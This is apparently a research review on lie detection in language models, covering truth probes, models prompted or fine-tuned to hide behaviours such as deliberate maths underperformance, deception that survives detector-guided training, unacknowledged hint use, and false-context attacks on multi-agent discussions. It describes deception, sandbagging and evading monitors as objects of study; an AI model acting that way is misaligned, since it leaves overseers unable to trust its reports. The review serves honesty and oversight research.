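So far, self-reports have mostly failed to match activations, but Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, found a case where they match. They asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models of 0.6 to 120 billion parameters questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" and used truth probes to check whether the models represented their answers as true.

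They trained the probes on questions with known answers, and included copies in which the system prompt told the model always to answer "Yes" or always to answer "No". A probe that only predicted the next word would fail on those copies. In Qwen3-32B, the average results on 51 general questions about sentience were:

| Question about | Model's probability of "Yes" | Probe's probability of "Yes" |
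|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Language models in general | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| The model itself | 0.12 | 0.07 |

When the system prompt told the model always to answer "Yes", its probability of "Yes" rose to nearly 1 for every question, while the probe's score for the model's sentience stayed below 0.25. This instruction is quite close to the one in the Lyon case. Part of the stability comes from training the probe under the same instruction, so it learned to ignore the instruction's effects. Even so, the result shows that the activations still contained the model's usual answer while it stated the opposite.

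A second kind of probe, based on the difference of means, gave a different result. Its score for the model's own sentience rose from about 0.15 to 0.79 when the model was told to answer "Yes", which looks as if the model's internal representation changed along with its stated answer. Kaiser and Enderby trust this probe less because it was less accurate on questions with known answers.

To test whether the better probe could catch an untruthful denial, they asked the model about knowledge that models learn to disclaim, such as how fraud works. The model denied having it, and the probe marked the denials as false. That is encouraging, but the training questions included similar ones about drugs and weapons, which used the same "you have knowledge about" wording and assumed that the model had the knowledge, so the probe may have learned to respond to that wording.

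As far as these probes can detect, the denials match what the models represent. The denials could still be false, because a model can be wrong about itself without lying. Training may also have shaped both the denial and the representation.

The evidence is weakest for the smallest models. Qwen3-0.6B gave "Yes" a probability of about 0.59 when asked about its own sentience, and the probe gave 0.55. Llama-3.2-3B firmly denied being sentient, but it also gave "Yes" a probability of only 0.30 when asked whether humans are sentient, so it probably didn't understand the questions. Agreement between statement and probe means little in such cases, because a model with no stable representation of the answer could also produce that agreement.

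## Comparing model families and sizes

Many size trends rest on only a few models. The effect of the system message grows with size across the Gemma 4 models, but these are all one family. Larger models' estimates match their later conduct more closely, but this evidence comes mainly from a few Qwen models. To find out whether small models in general keep what they state separate from what they represent, a tester has to compare several sizes and families while changing as little else as possible.

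### Keeping everything else equal

Each model needs its own knowledge check, so different models are tested on different questions. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model passes the check on 600 of 1,000 questions and a 1-billion-parameter model passes it on 200. The larger model's 600 will include more obscure facts, and if its representations of those facts are less stable, it could look worse than the smaller model for that reason alone. The tester can report each model's results both on its own questions and on the questions every model passed.

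Every model should get the same prompt wording, in the chat format its developer used in training. The scoring method can also change which model appears more accurate. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether Qwen3 models could tell if a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Based on their written replies, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 93% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 85%, but 113 of the larger model's 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". When the comparison used only the scores the models gave to those two words, the larger model was right 94% of the time and the smaller one 92%.

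The best layer to probe also varies between models. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters to distinguish replies given under an instruction to lie from honest ones. Kumar then tested the probes on replies in eight styles, such as those of a pirate or a poet. The average AUC was 0.65, 0.76, 0.61 and 0.49 respectively, so the probes did worst on the largest model. In a second experiment, Kumar probed layer 34 of the largest model instead of layer 27. Probes trained without styled text then averaged 0.92 on that model and 0.91 on the 4-billion-parameter model. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the AUC on the other four to 0.98 for both models. Kumar attributes the apparent size trend to narrow training data, but most of the gap between these two models had disappeared before Kumar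 added the styled examples.

Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B differ in size, family and training. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore adds Qwen3-4B, which differs from Qwen3-1.7B mainly in size. Their developer may still have trained the two models differently. A trend is more convincing if it appears at three or more sizes and in a second family.

Every figure also needs an interval, and testers can easily make it too narrow. Asking about 100 facts in 10 wordings each gives 1,000 answers, but answers about the same fact tend to go together. If *n* is the number of answers, *m* the number per fact and *r* the correlation between answers about the same fact, the answers carry about as much information as

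*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, that is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182.

A cluster bootstrap accounts for the similarity between questions built from the same pattern. Villuri and colleagues' 1,200 questions came from 30 patterns of argument, each filled in with different topics. They drew 30 patterns at random, allowing repeats, kept all the questions from each, and recalculated the AUC. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For one probe with an AUC of 0.964, the interval ran from 0.950 to 0.976. To compare two models, a tester can use the same draws for both and calculate an interval for the difference in AUC.

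### Thirty-one models told to lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used only trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For each question, they recorded one reply under a prompt encouraging honesty and one under a prompt encouraging a lie, drawn from 64 prompts of each kind. The lying prompts used pressure, roleplay or direct instruction, and half of them also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

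Four detectors then tried to pick out the lies:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the reply and any written reasoning before it, but not the prompt that asked for the lie.
- The Apollo probe, named after the research group that developed it, read the activations over the model's answer. Its training data were true and false facts under honest and deceptive prompts.
- The Did-You-Lie probe read the activations at the "yes" or "no" the model gave when asked whether it had just lied.
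- The unrelated-questions classifier used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 follow-up questions that had nothing to do with the answer.

Cooney and colleagues trained the last three separately for each model and set their thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary replies. They measured balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies left unflagged, so random guessing scores 0.5.

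The table shows all the small models in the results, with two larger ones for comparison. The index is a general capability score published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Model | Index | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 15 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
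| Qwen3-4B | 14 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | none | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

To summarise how detection changes with capability, Cooney and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two measures. If no models tie, it is

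ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when they are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

For example, ranking the first five models in the table by the Apollo probe's accuracy instead of the index swaps only Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each moves one rank, so Σ*d*² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because five of the 120 possible orders give 0.9 or more, so a random order would reach that about 4% of the time.

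The correlation between model size and the Apollo probe's accuracy is −0.22 when the same five models are ranked by the parameter counts in their names, with the three 4-billion-parameter models tied for the middle rank. In this group, the probe is more accurate on more capable models but not on larger ones.

Across all the models, balanced accuracy correlated with the index at 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector, and the correlation was statistically significant for all four detectors. With about 30 models, a correlation of 0.41 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.7. Many of the models are closely related, so the real uncertainty is larger.

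These correlations measure how detection changes with capability, which is a poor proxy for parameter count. Cooney and colleagues note that the index ranks Llama 3.3 70B below the reasoning version of Qwen 3.5 2B, which has about one thirty-fifth as many parameters. In the table, Llama 3.3 70B has the same index score as Qwen3-4B.

Results are less consistent across sizes within a family. In Qwen3, the Apollo probe's accuracy rose from 0.64 at 4 billion parameters to 0.74 at 8 billion and 0.87 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.74 at 32 billion. In Gemma 4, the trend depended on the probe. The Apollo probe's accuracy rose steadily from 0.79 in E2B to 0.95 in the 31-billion-parameter model, while the Did-You-Lie probe's accuracy fell from 0.82 in E4B to 0.68 in the largest model.

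The Apollo probe's accuracy rose from 0.64 on Qwen3-4B to 0.89 on Qwen3.5-4B, although the two models have about the same number of parameters. This change was larger than most of the differences between sizes. So a weak result from one small model may not apply to its successor.

The judge's scores depend heavily on whether a model reasons in writing. The four lowest scores, from 0.52 to 0.60, came from Gemma 2, two Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.3 70B, none of which was built to reason in writing before answering. Three of these models also have some of the lowest scores on the index, and the fourth has no index score. Part of the correlation between the judge's scores and capability probably reflects how much text the judge had to read.

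Model families also differ in how reliable their self-descriptions are, which matters for lie detectors that rely on asking a model "did you lie?" Cooney and colleagues asked models 11 questions about deliberate underperformance and other hidden behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B gave false confessions on six, Llama-3.3-70B on three, and Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models on none.

### Models trained to lie

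Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 versions of Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B to hide a behaviour. For example, some assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender, and others made deliberate mistakes in mathematics when asked in English. The models wrote about the behaviour in their reasoning but denied it in their answers.

The researchers tested whether the hidden belief affected other tasks, because a model that has only learned to recite a denial isn't lying. For example, they asked the models that assumed a gender to translate an English sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. On new tasks like this, the Qwen 3.5 versions acted on the assumed gender in 60% of cases and the Qwen 3.6 versions in 78%. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems.

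The detectors that didn't read the written reasoning did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie → trained to lie | AUC, told to lie → trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, but its AUC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies above honest answers. Much of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary replies. The failure still matters for anyone monitoring a model in use, who has to choose a threshold before seeing any of its lies.

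Training wasn't the only cause of the drop. When the researchers simply prompted an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B to hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.51. These two detectors fail on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so training better explains its decline.

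The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers included only replies whose reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief, which favours any detector that reads the reasoning. Because all 13 models have 27 billion parameters, the experiment doesn't show whether trained lies are harder or easier to detect in small models.

### Deception that survives training against a detector

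In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues at the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. When the lie detector caught 99% of lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% of replies in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest.

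These percentages describe how the models behaved after a further round of training, in which the detector had helped to choose the examples:

1. The researchers trained a linear probe on each model's middle layer to tell deceptive replies from truthful ones.
2. They ran it on pairs of replies, one truthful and one deceptive.
3. If the probe missed the deceptive reply, a simulated cheap reviewer preferred it to the truthful one 73% of the time. If the probe flagged it, a simulated expert preferred it only 12% of the time.
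4. They trained the model on these preferences.
5. They counted how many of its new replies were deceptive and escaped the probe, now at a fixed threshold.

The detector's performance hardly varied with model size, and its AUC was above 0.98 for every model. Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the larger models already being less deceptive just before the last stage of training. The result is encouraging for this training method, but it doesn't show that small models represent the truth less clearly when they lie.

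The downward trend was fairly solid for Llama when the detector caught at least 80% of lies, and it held even with the 405-billion-parameter model excluded, which the researchers ran only a few times. In Qwen3, the trend was clear when the detector caught 90% or 99% of lies, but not when it caught 70% or fewer.

Model family made a large difference only when the detector had to work on unfamiliar data. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same kind of conversation it was tested on wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest replies in Llama and 1.9% in Qwen. When Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained detectors on the MASK honesty tests, the detectors wrongly flagged 3.7% of honest replies in Llama and at least 43% in Qwen. Every lie in the main test contradicted information in the conversation, so a monitor could have caught it by reading the text.

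### Admitting that a hint changed the answer

With models that reason in writing, researchers can also compare what changed an answer with what the model writes about it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered first without a hint, then with hints pointing to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted option, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint as a reason.

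Models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of such cases. The number of parameters a model uses for each token explained only 7% of the variation (*R*² = 0.07). QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B are the same size but acknowledged hints 56.3% and 81.0% of the time. The rates for the two smallest models with published sizes, OLMo-3-7B and Nemotron-Nano-9B, were 56.9% and 60.9%.

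Young concludes that family and training method predict acknowledgement better than size does. The evidence against a strong effect of size is reasonable for a sample of 12 models, but the evidence for family and training method is weaker because six of the nine families have only one model each. Young also didn't fit a statistical model that directly compares the effects of family, training method and size.

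The ranking also depends on who judges the reasoning. The figures above come from using Claude Sonnet 4 to check the reasoning for signs that the answer depended on the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared them with figures from a second method, which first searched for phrases mentioning the hint and then sent the remaining cases to three other models.

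| Model | Acknowledged the hint, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged the hint, phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 81.0% | 71.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |

The larger OLMo model acknowledged hints more often than the smaller one under the first method but less often under the second. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first among the 12 models under the second method and seventh under the first. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.67, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.90. An ordinary interval for OLMo-3-7B's 56.9% would be about 4 points either way, far smaller than the 23-point gap between the methods. Such intervals account only for chance variation in which cases were sampled, so a tester comparing families should also score the replies in more than one way.

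Models were least likely to mention hints that appealed to social pressure. By Claude's judgement, they acknowledged 35.5% of hints about an answer they had supposedly given earlier and 53.9% of those from a professor, compared with 79.4% of those that offered a stolen answer key. Hint-related keywords appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases but in the final answer in only 28.6%. Young describes this gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, so models that gave a short reply without mentioning the hint may just have been following instructions.

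### Why detection may fail in a small model

If a probe can't identify a small model's lies, the model may not have learned the correct answers. It may instead have learned them and still represent them while lying, but in a form the probe doesn't detect well. Or its internal representation may have changed to match what it states, leaving no separation to find.

A lack of knowledge probably explains part of the difference between small and large models, as Vicidomini's lower probe scores on less familiar facts suggested. Villuri and colleagues varied the difficulty of a single task by changing the length of an ant's path on a grid. They described the ant's moves and asked Qwen3-0.6B whether the ant had ended at a given point. A probe had an AUC of 0.70 on paths of two or three moves, but only 0.58 on paths of four to six. The model seems to have worked out some of the shorter paths and almost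 none of the longer ones.

A small model can represent an answer clearly even when it doesn't state it. On Villuri and colleagues' logic questions, a probe on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 had an AUC of 0.964, although the model answered "yes" to all 1,200 of them. Probes for deception did better in larger models in a study Kumar cites, where they were near chance in Qwen models of 1.5 billion parameters and reached 0.8 to 0.9 in models of 7 to 14 billion.

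This model would fail any knowledge check based on its answers. But the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887, so it usually favoured "yes" more strongly when "yes" was correct. Moving the threshold between the two words raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. By 4 billion parameters, the answer scores were almost as informative as the probe (0.979 against 0.989). A probe on the smallest model still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises, so some of this information had little to do with logic, apparently because many of the false conclusions looked implausible.

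A high probe score also doesn't prove that a model has a clear representation of lying. Kumar's probes had an AUC of at least 0.998 at every size from 1 to 27 billion parameters. But 29% to 41% of the replies labelled deceptive may not have been, because the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. In the two sizes that Kumar checked, the probes flagged those replies just as reliably as real lies, so they had probably learned to detect the instruction.

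Three measurements can distinguish between the explanations. The first is the AUC of the model's answer scores under a neutral prompt. The second is the AUC of a truth probe trained under that prompt and applied, unchanged, when the model is instructed to answer falsely. The third is how well a new linear probe predicts the truth when trained on an equal mix of neutral and lying prompts. In that mix, neither the model's upcoming answer nor the instruction predicts the truth, so the new probe can't succeed by detecting either one.

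| Explanation | Answer scores, neutral prompt | Original probe, lying prompt | New probe, both prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the answers | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| The truth is still represented, but the original probe reads it badly | Near 1 | Often about 0.5 | Near 1 |
| The representation moved with the statement | Near 1 | Near 0 | About 0.5 |

These values are idealised. If the new probe fails at every layer, the model may still represent the truth in a form that a linear probe can't read. Running the same procedure on a larger model from the same family, with questions that both models can answer correctly, helps show whether the procedure works at all.

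None of these comparisons across sizes includes all three measurements. Villuri and colleagues compared answer scores with probes but never told the models to lie. Cooney and colleagues told 31 models to lie, but their detectors tested for signs of lying, not for the true answer. Any of the three explanations could therefore account for the lower scores of some small models, although Cooney and colleagues' knowledge check makes ignorance less likely.

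## Deciding how far to rely on a model, given the test results

Suppose a small model, following an instruction, says that the capital of France is Lyon, and a boundary test has established what its activations represent as it answers. A user needs to know whether the true answer can still be recovered. If the model still represents Paris as the capital, a probe or a second question may recover it. If the model now represents Lyon as the capital, the true answer can't be recovered from that run. If it had no stable representation of the capital, a probe's reading is as unreliable as the model's stated answer.

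### Recovering an answer the model still represents

A truth probe scores claims, so it can't generate an answer. To recover "Paris" as the capital of France, the user has to put each candidate city into the same sentence and choose the city with the highest score. For an obscure fact, the right answer may not be among the candidates.

The probe must also respond to the truth, not to the answer the prompt calls for. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe that responds to the prompted answer can still do well on new questions of the same kind.

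Asking a model whether its own reply contained falsehoods doesn't require open weights. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Claude models judged their own replies this way, with an average AUC of 0.82 across five settings. In three of those settings, the models had been trained to lie or conceal something. Quoting the conversation back to the model worked better than asking in the next turn whether it had lied. Truth probes did poorly in the two settings where the researchers first tried them, but in another setting, a single sparse-autoencoder feature for "correct multiple-choice answer" identified every false answer from Claude Haiku 3.5.

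A model may also report errors it didn't make. Wang and colleagues trained one model to do worse at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. When they let the conversation continue after a solution, the model reported an error after 77% of its wrong solutions and 40% of its right ones.

Asking a model whether it lied looks much less reliable when the model is small. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked open models about their own lies. Qwen3-235B recognised them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the prompt, and smaller models were near chance. The models did better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?", possibly because a model playing a role tends to stay in it. So if a small model still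 represents the truth, a well-tested probe may be the only practical way to detect it.

### When a model doesn't act on what it represents

The definition of a boundary also requires the model to use its representation, and a model can fail to do so even when it isn't told to say something false. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open models of 20 to 70 billion parameters in games with hidden information. In one game, two players repeatedly choose A or B at the same time, and the model has to work out the opponent's habits from earlier rounds. Probes trained on the activations just before each move estimated four of the five hidden facts more accurately than the models did when asked in words.

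An estimate of the opponent's habits is enough to choose a move. Suppose that A earns 6 points against A and 2 against B, while B earns 3 against A and 5 against B. If the opponent plays B 70% of the time, the expected scores are

A: 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2

B: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 4.4

so the model should play B. In about 95% of games, choosing moves this way from the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama-3.1-70B's play covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play.

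A bias towards the letter A was part of the problem. When A was the better move, a model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when B was better, B's probability was lower and varied widely. Steering the activations towards a different estimate of the opponent's habits moved the model's play in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance.

The 95% figure is weaker evidence of a hidden belief than it seems. A simple predictor that saw only the game information in the prompt estimated the opponent's habits nearly as well as the probe did, so the activations may have held little more than a record of past moves. But the models failed to act on the estimates they stated, and that result doesn't depend on a probe. A user can therefore ask for the estimate and let ordinary software choose the action. Putting the probe's estimate into the prompt was not a reliable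 substitute, because it changed the models' moves a lot without consistently improving their scores.

None of these models was small. In GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial model, the gap between the estimates it stated and the moves it made mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

### When the representation follows the prompt

If a false document has changed a model's internal representation of the French capital from Paris to Lyon, the model may then answer that the Rhône flows through the capital, and a truth probe would not flag the answer as false. Before accepting the probe's result, a tester should check that the probe still works with the document in context, since *How Context Shapes Truth* reports that adding context changes both the direction and the size of the truth signal.

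In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), Huang, Zou and colleagues tested how false context affects a group. Ten copies of a model discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and in some groups one or three copies kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers asked each of the other copies the question in a separate call that the group couldn't see. They used six models, none with a published size below 24 billion parameters.

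Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. The effect was much less visible in the discussions. With three attackers, agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of the turns that followed an attacker's message, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. In one group, an agent privately answered that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies (he was born in Amsterdam), but in the chat it only remarked on the disagreement.

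The private question told agents to draw on the discussion as well as their knowledge, so a false answer might have only summarised what the group had said. To check this, Huang and colleagues asked a second question about the agent's own view. Agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the truth in only 9.1% of cases.

Private answers are still statements, and nobody read these models' activations, so the result doesn't show whether their internal representations had changed. The models may still have represented the truth and deferred to the group in every answer. In either case, the user can ask a copy of the model that hasn't read the discussion. The agents carried nothing from one call to the next except the last five rounds of discussion, which were included in the prompt with each private question. A fresh copy should therefore answer about as well as the agents did before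 the discussion, when only 0.2% of private answers were the false one. This won't help if further training has put the falsehood into the model's parameters.

Knowing more facts did little to stop models from abandoning correct answers. HY3, a model from Tencent, and gpt-oss-120b each answered 85% of one set of questions correctly before the discussion. With three attackers, HY3 abandoned its correct answers on 25% of the facts it had known, and gpt-oss-120b did so on 80%. Passing the knowledge check therefore doesn't indicate that a model will keep its answer when the prompt contradicts it.

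### What a missing boundary gains and costs

A model can't conceal the truth about a claim if its internal representation changes to match what it states, because concealment requires it to keep representing and using the truth while stating something else. Such a model's later work will rely on the same falsehood it stated, so ordinary fact-checking can find the error in what it writes.

The group discussions show a limit to this advantage. Agents whose private answer was false publicly endorsed the false claim in only 34.3% of turns, and mostly ignored it or hedged. A model can adopt a falsehood from its prompt without repeating it, so someone reading the transcript may still miss that the model is relying on it.

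The main drawback is weaker protection against false context. An attacker can supply false text through a web page the model retrieves or a message from another agent, without access to the weights. Adding more copies of the same model helps little. When Huang and colleagues paired one attacker with a single ordinary agent, the agent ended with the false answer 45.6% of the time. With nine ordinary agents, the rate was 39.3%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

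The model is also less able to correct itself if its internal representation changes to match what it states. Yang and Jia's small models took back wrong answers mostly when their activations represented those answers as wrong, and that signal would be gone. In the group discussions, agents that still gave the true answer in private rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns. Among agents that had held the true answer and then spoke first in a round, 27.8% of those that endorsed the false claim gave the false answer privately afterwards, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. Huang and colleagues didn't control what the agents wrote, so the endorsement may have been a sign that an agent's private answer was already changing.

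For a small model that answers from retrieved documents, false documents are probably a bigger concern than concealment, because they are common and concealment is a danger only if the model has something to conceal.

### When there was nothing stable to begin with

If the model fails the knowledge check, a change of answer under pressure may just be random variation. Hopkins and colleagues had this problem when they labelled examples of sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion. At first, they counted any change towards the user's view as sycophantic. But adding an opinion to the prompt sometimes shifted answers at random in both directions, so they also counted random shifts towards the user as lies. A second round of labelling, in which GPT-5 saw all the available information, changed about a quarter of the labels across the whole dataset.

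A probe that agrees with such an answer adds little evidence that the answer is correct, since both may reflect the same guess. It is sensible to treat the answer as a guess and look up the correct one elsewhere.

### How many of a detector's flags are right

Even when a detector is fairly accurate, most of the answers it flags can be false alarms. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 5% of them knowingly false. A detector flags 84% of the knowingly false answers (its hit rate) and correctly leaves 84% of the others alone (its specificity). It therefore flags 42 of the 50 knowingly false answers and 152 of the other 950, so only 42 of its 194 flags, or about 22%, are right.

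In general, if *p* is the share of knowingly false answers, *s* the hit rate and *c* the specificity, the share of flags that are right is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to the same 1,000 answers. The second row uses the same detector with a stricter threshold, assuming its scores follow bell curves of equal width. The last two rows use error rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured, first in Llama with matching training data, then in Qwen with a different kind of training data.

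| Detector | False answers flagged, of 50 | Other answers flagged, of 950 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% hit rate, 84% specificity | 42 | 152 | 22% |
| Same detector, 99% specificity | 18 | about 10 | about 65% |
| 90% hit rate, 99.7% specificity | 45 | 3 | 94% |
| 90% hit rate, 57% specificity | 45 | 409 | 10% |

The stricter threshold makes a flag much more informative but misses nearly two thirds of the false answers. Using the detector on answers unlike those it was trained on does far more damage, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of honest answers.

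An unflagged answer is a little safer to rely on than the average answer. In the first row, 8 of the 806 unflagged answers (1%) are false, compared with 5% of all answers.

A second detector with the same accuracy would also flag about 35 of the 42 false answers and 24 of the 152 others, so 59% of the answers flagged twice would be false. These figures hold only if the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both read the same activations or learned from the same data.

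An accuracy of 84% is close to the medians that Cooney and colleagues found for prompted lies, but their probes did much worse on lies that models had been trained to tell. At a balanced accuracy of 0.50, only about 5% of flags would be right, the same as if answers were flagged at random.

In practice, a user rarely knows how many of a model's answers contradict what it internally represents. Wang and colleagues ran their self-judging models on replies to ordinary requests, and most of the models flagged around 5% of the replies. Some of those replies did contain errors, so the researchers couldn't say what the right rate was.

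### Training a model to be honest

Making the model's answers more honest would reduce the need for a detector. Wang and colleagues trained their Claude models on prompts that encouraged deception, paired with honest replies. In one example, a system prompt told a car-repair assistant to play down safety faults, and in the training reply the assistant admitted this when the user asked. The examples were unrelated to the five test settings, yet the average honesty rate rose from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that called for honesty raised it to 65%. Training on other material, such as computer code, had clearly less effect, so the gain didn't come only from the models forgetting their earlier training to lie.

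The training data contained no answers to the test questions, so the models must already have had the knowledge they began to state. This doesn't establish that their activations represented the truth while they were lying, and neither do the recovered answers in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

*Spilling the Beans* (2025) found a similar transfer. The researchers trained a model to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. When questioned, the model also tended to confess the details of a hidden objective, even though the prompt pressured it to conceal that objective.

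It is unclear how far this applies to small models. Wang and colleagues tested only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, whose sizes Anthropic hasn't published. In two settings, they kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly when it wasn't under pressure to lie, and fewer questions would meet that standard with a small model. Honesty training can't supply a fact that the model never learned, though it might teach the model to admit that it doesn't know.

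Hopkins and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models, which are closer to the small range, to recognise their own lies. They used half of the lie types for training and tested the models on the rest. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than prompting alone. Training on denials of one ability transferred to deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't transfer to roleplay. The models seem to have learned what particular kinds of lie look like. The researchers add that a role may change what a model believes, so some of the "lies" in their data may not have been lies.

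If developers penalise a model whenever a probe flags it, the model may learn to evade the probe while keeping the behaviour the probe was meant to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened with models trained directly to lower such a monitor's score. After any honesty training, a tester should therefore repeat the boundary test with a newly trained probe.

### Checking a claim about a boundary

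Someone reading another person's claim that a model has a boundary, or lacks one, can check five things:

1. **Knowledge check.** The tester should have run one and reported how many questions failed. Without it, a missing boundary may just be missing knowledge.
2. **Controls.** The tester should have scored false claims as well as true ones and shown that the probe still worked under the new prompt.
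3. **Causal test.** Unless the tester has steered the model and compared the effect with that of a random direction, a steady probe score shows only that the information was present.
4. **More than one family.** A result from one model is a result about that model, and a test designed for one may misfire on another. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt meant to make models lie about a dangerous biology question by answering with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, which would deceive nobody.
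5. **What the probe was trained on.** The training data should mix cases where the true answer matches the answer the prompt calls for with cases where it doesn't, unlike the data for the probes of Long and colleagues.
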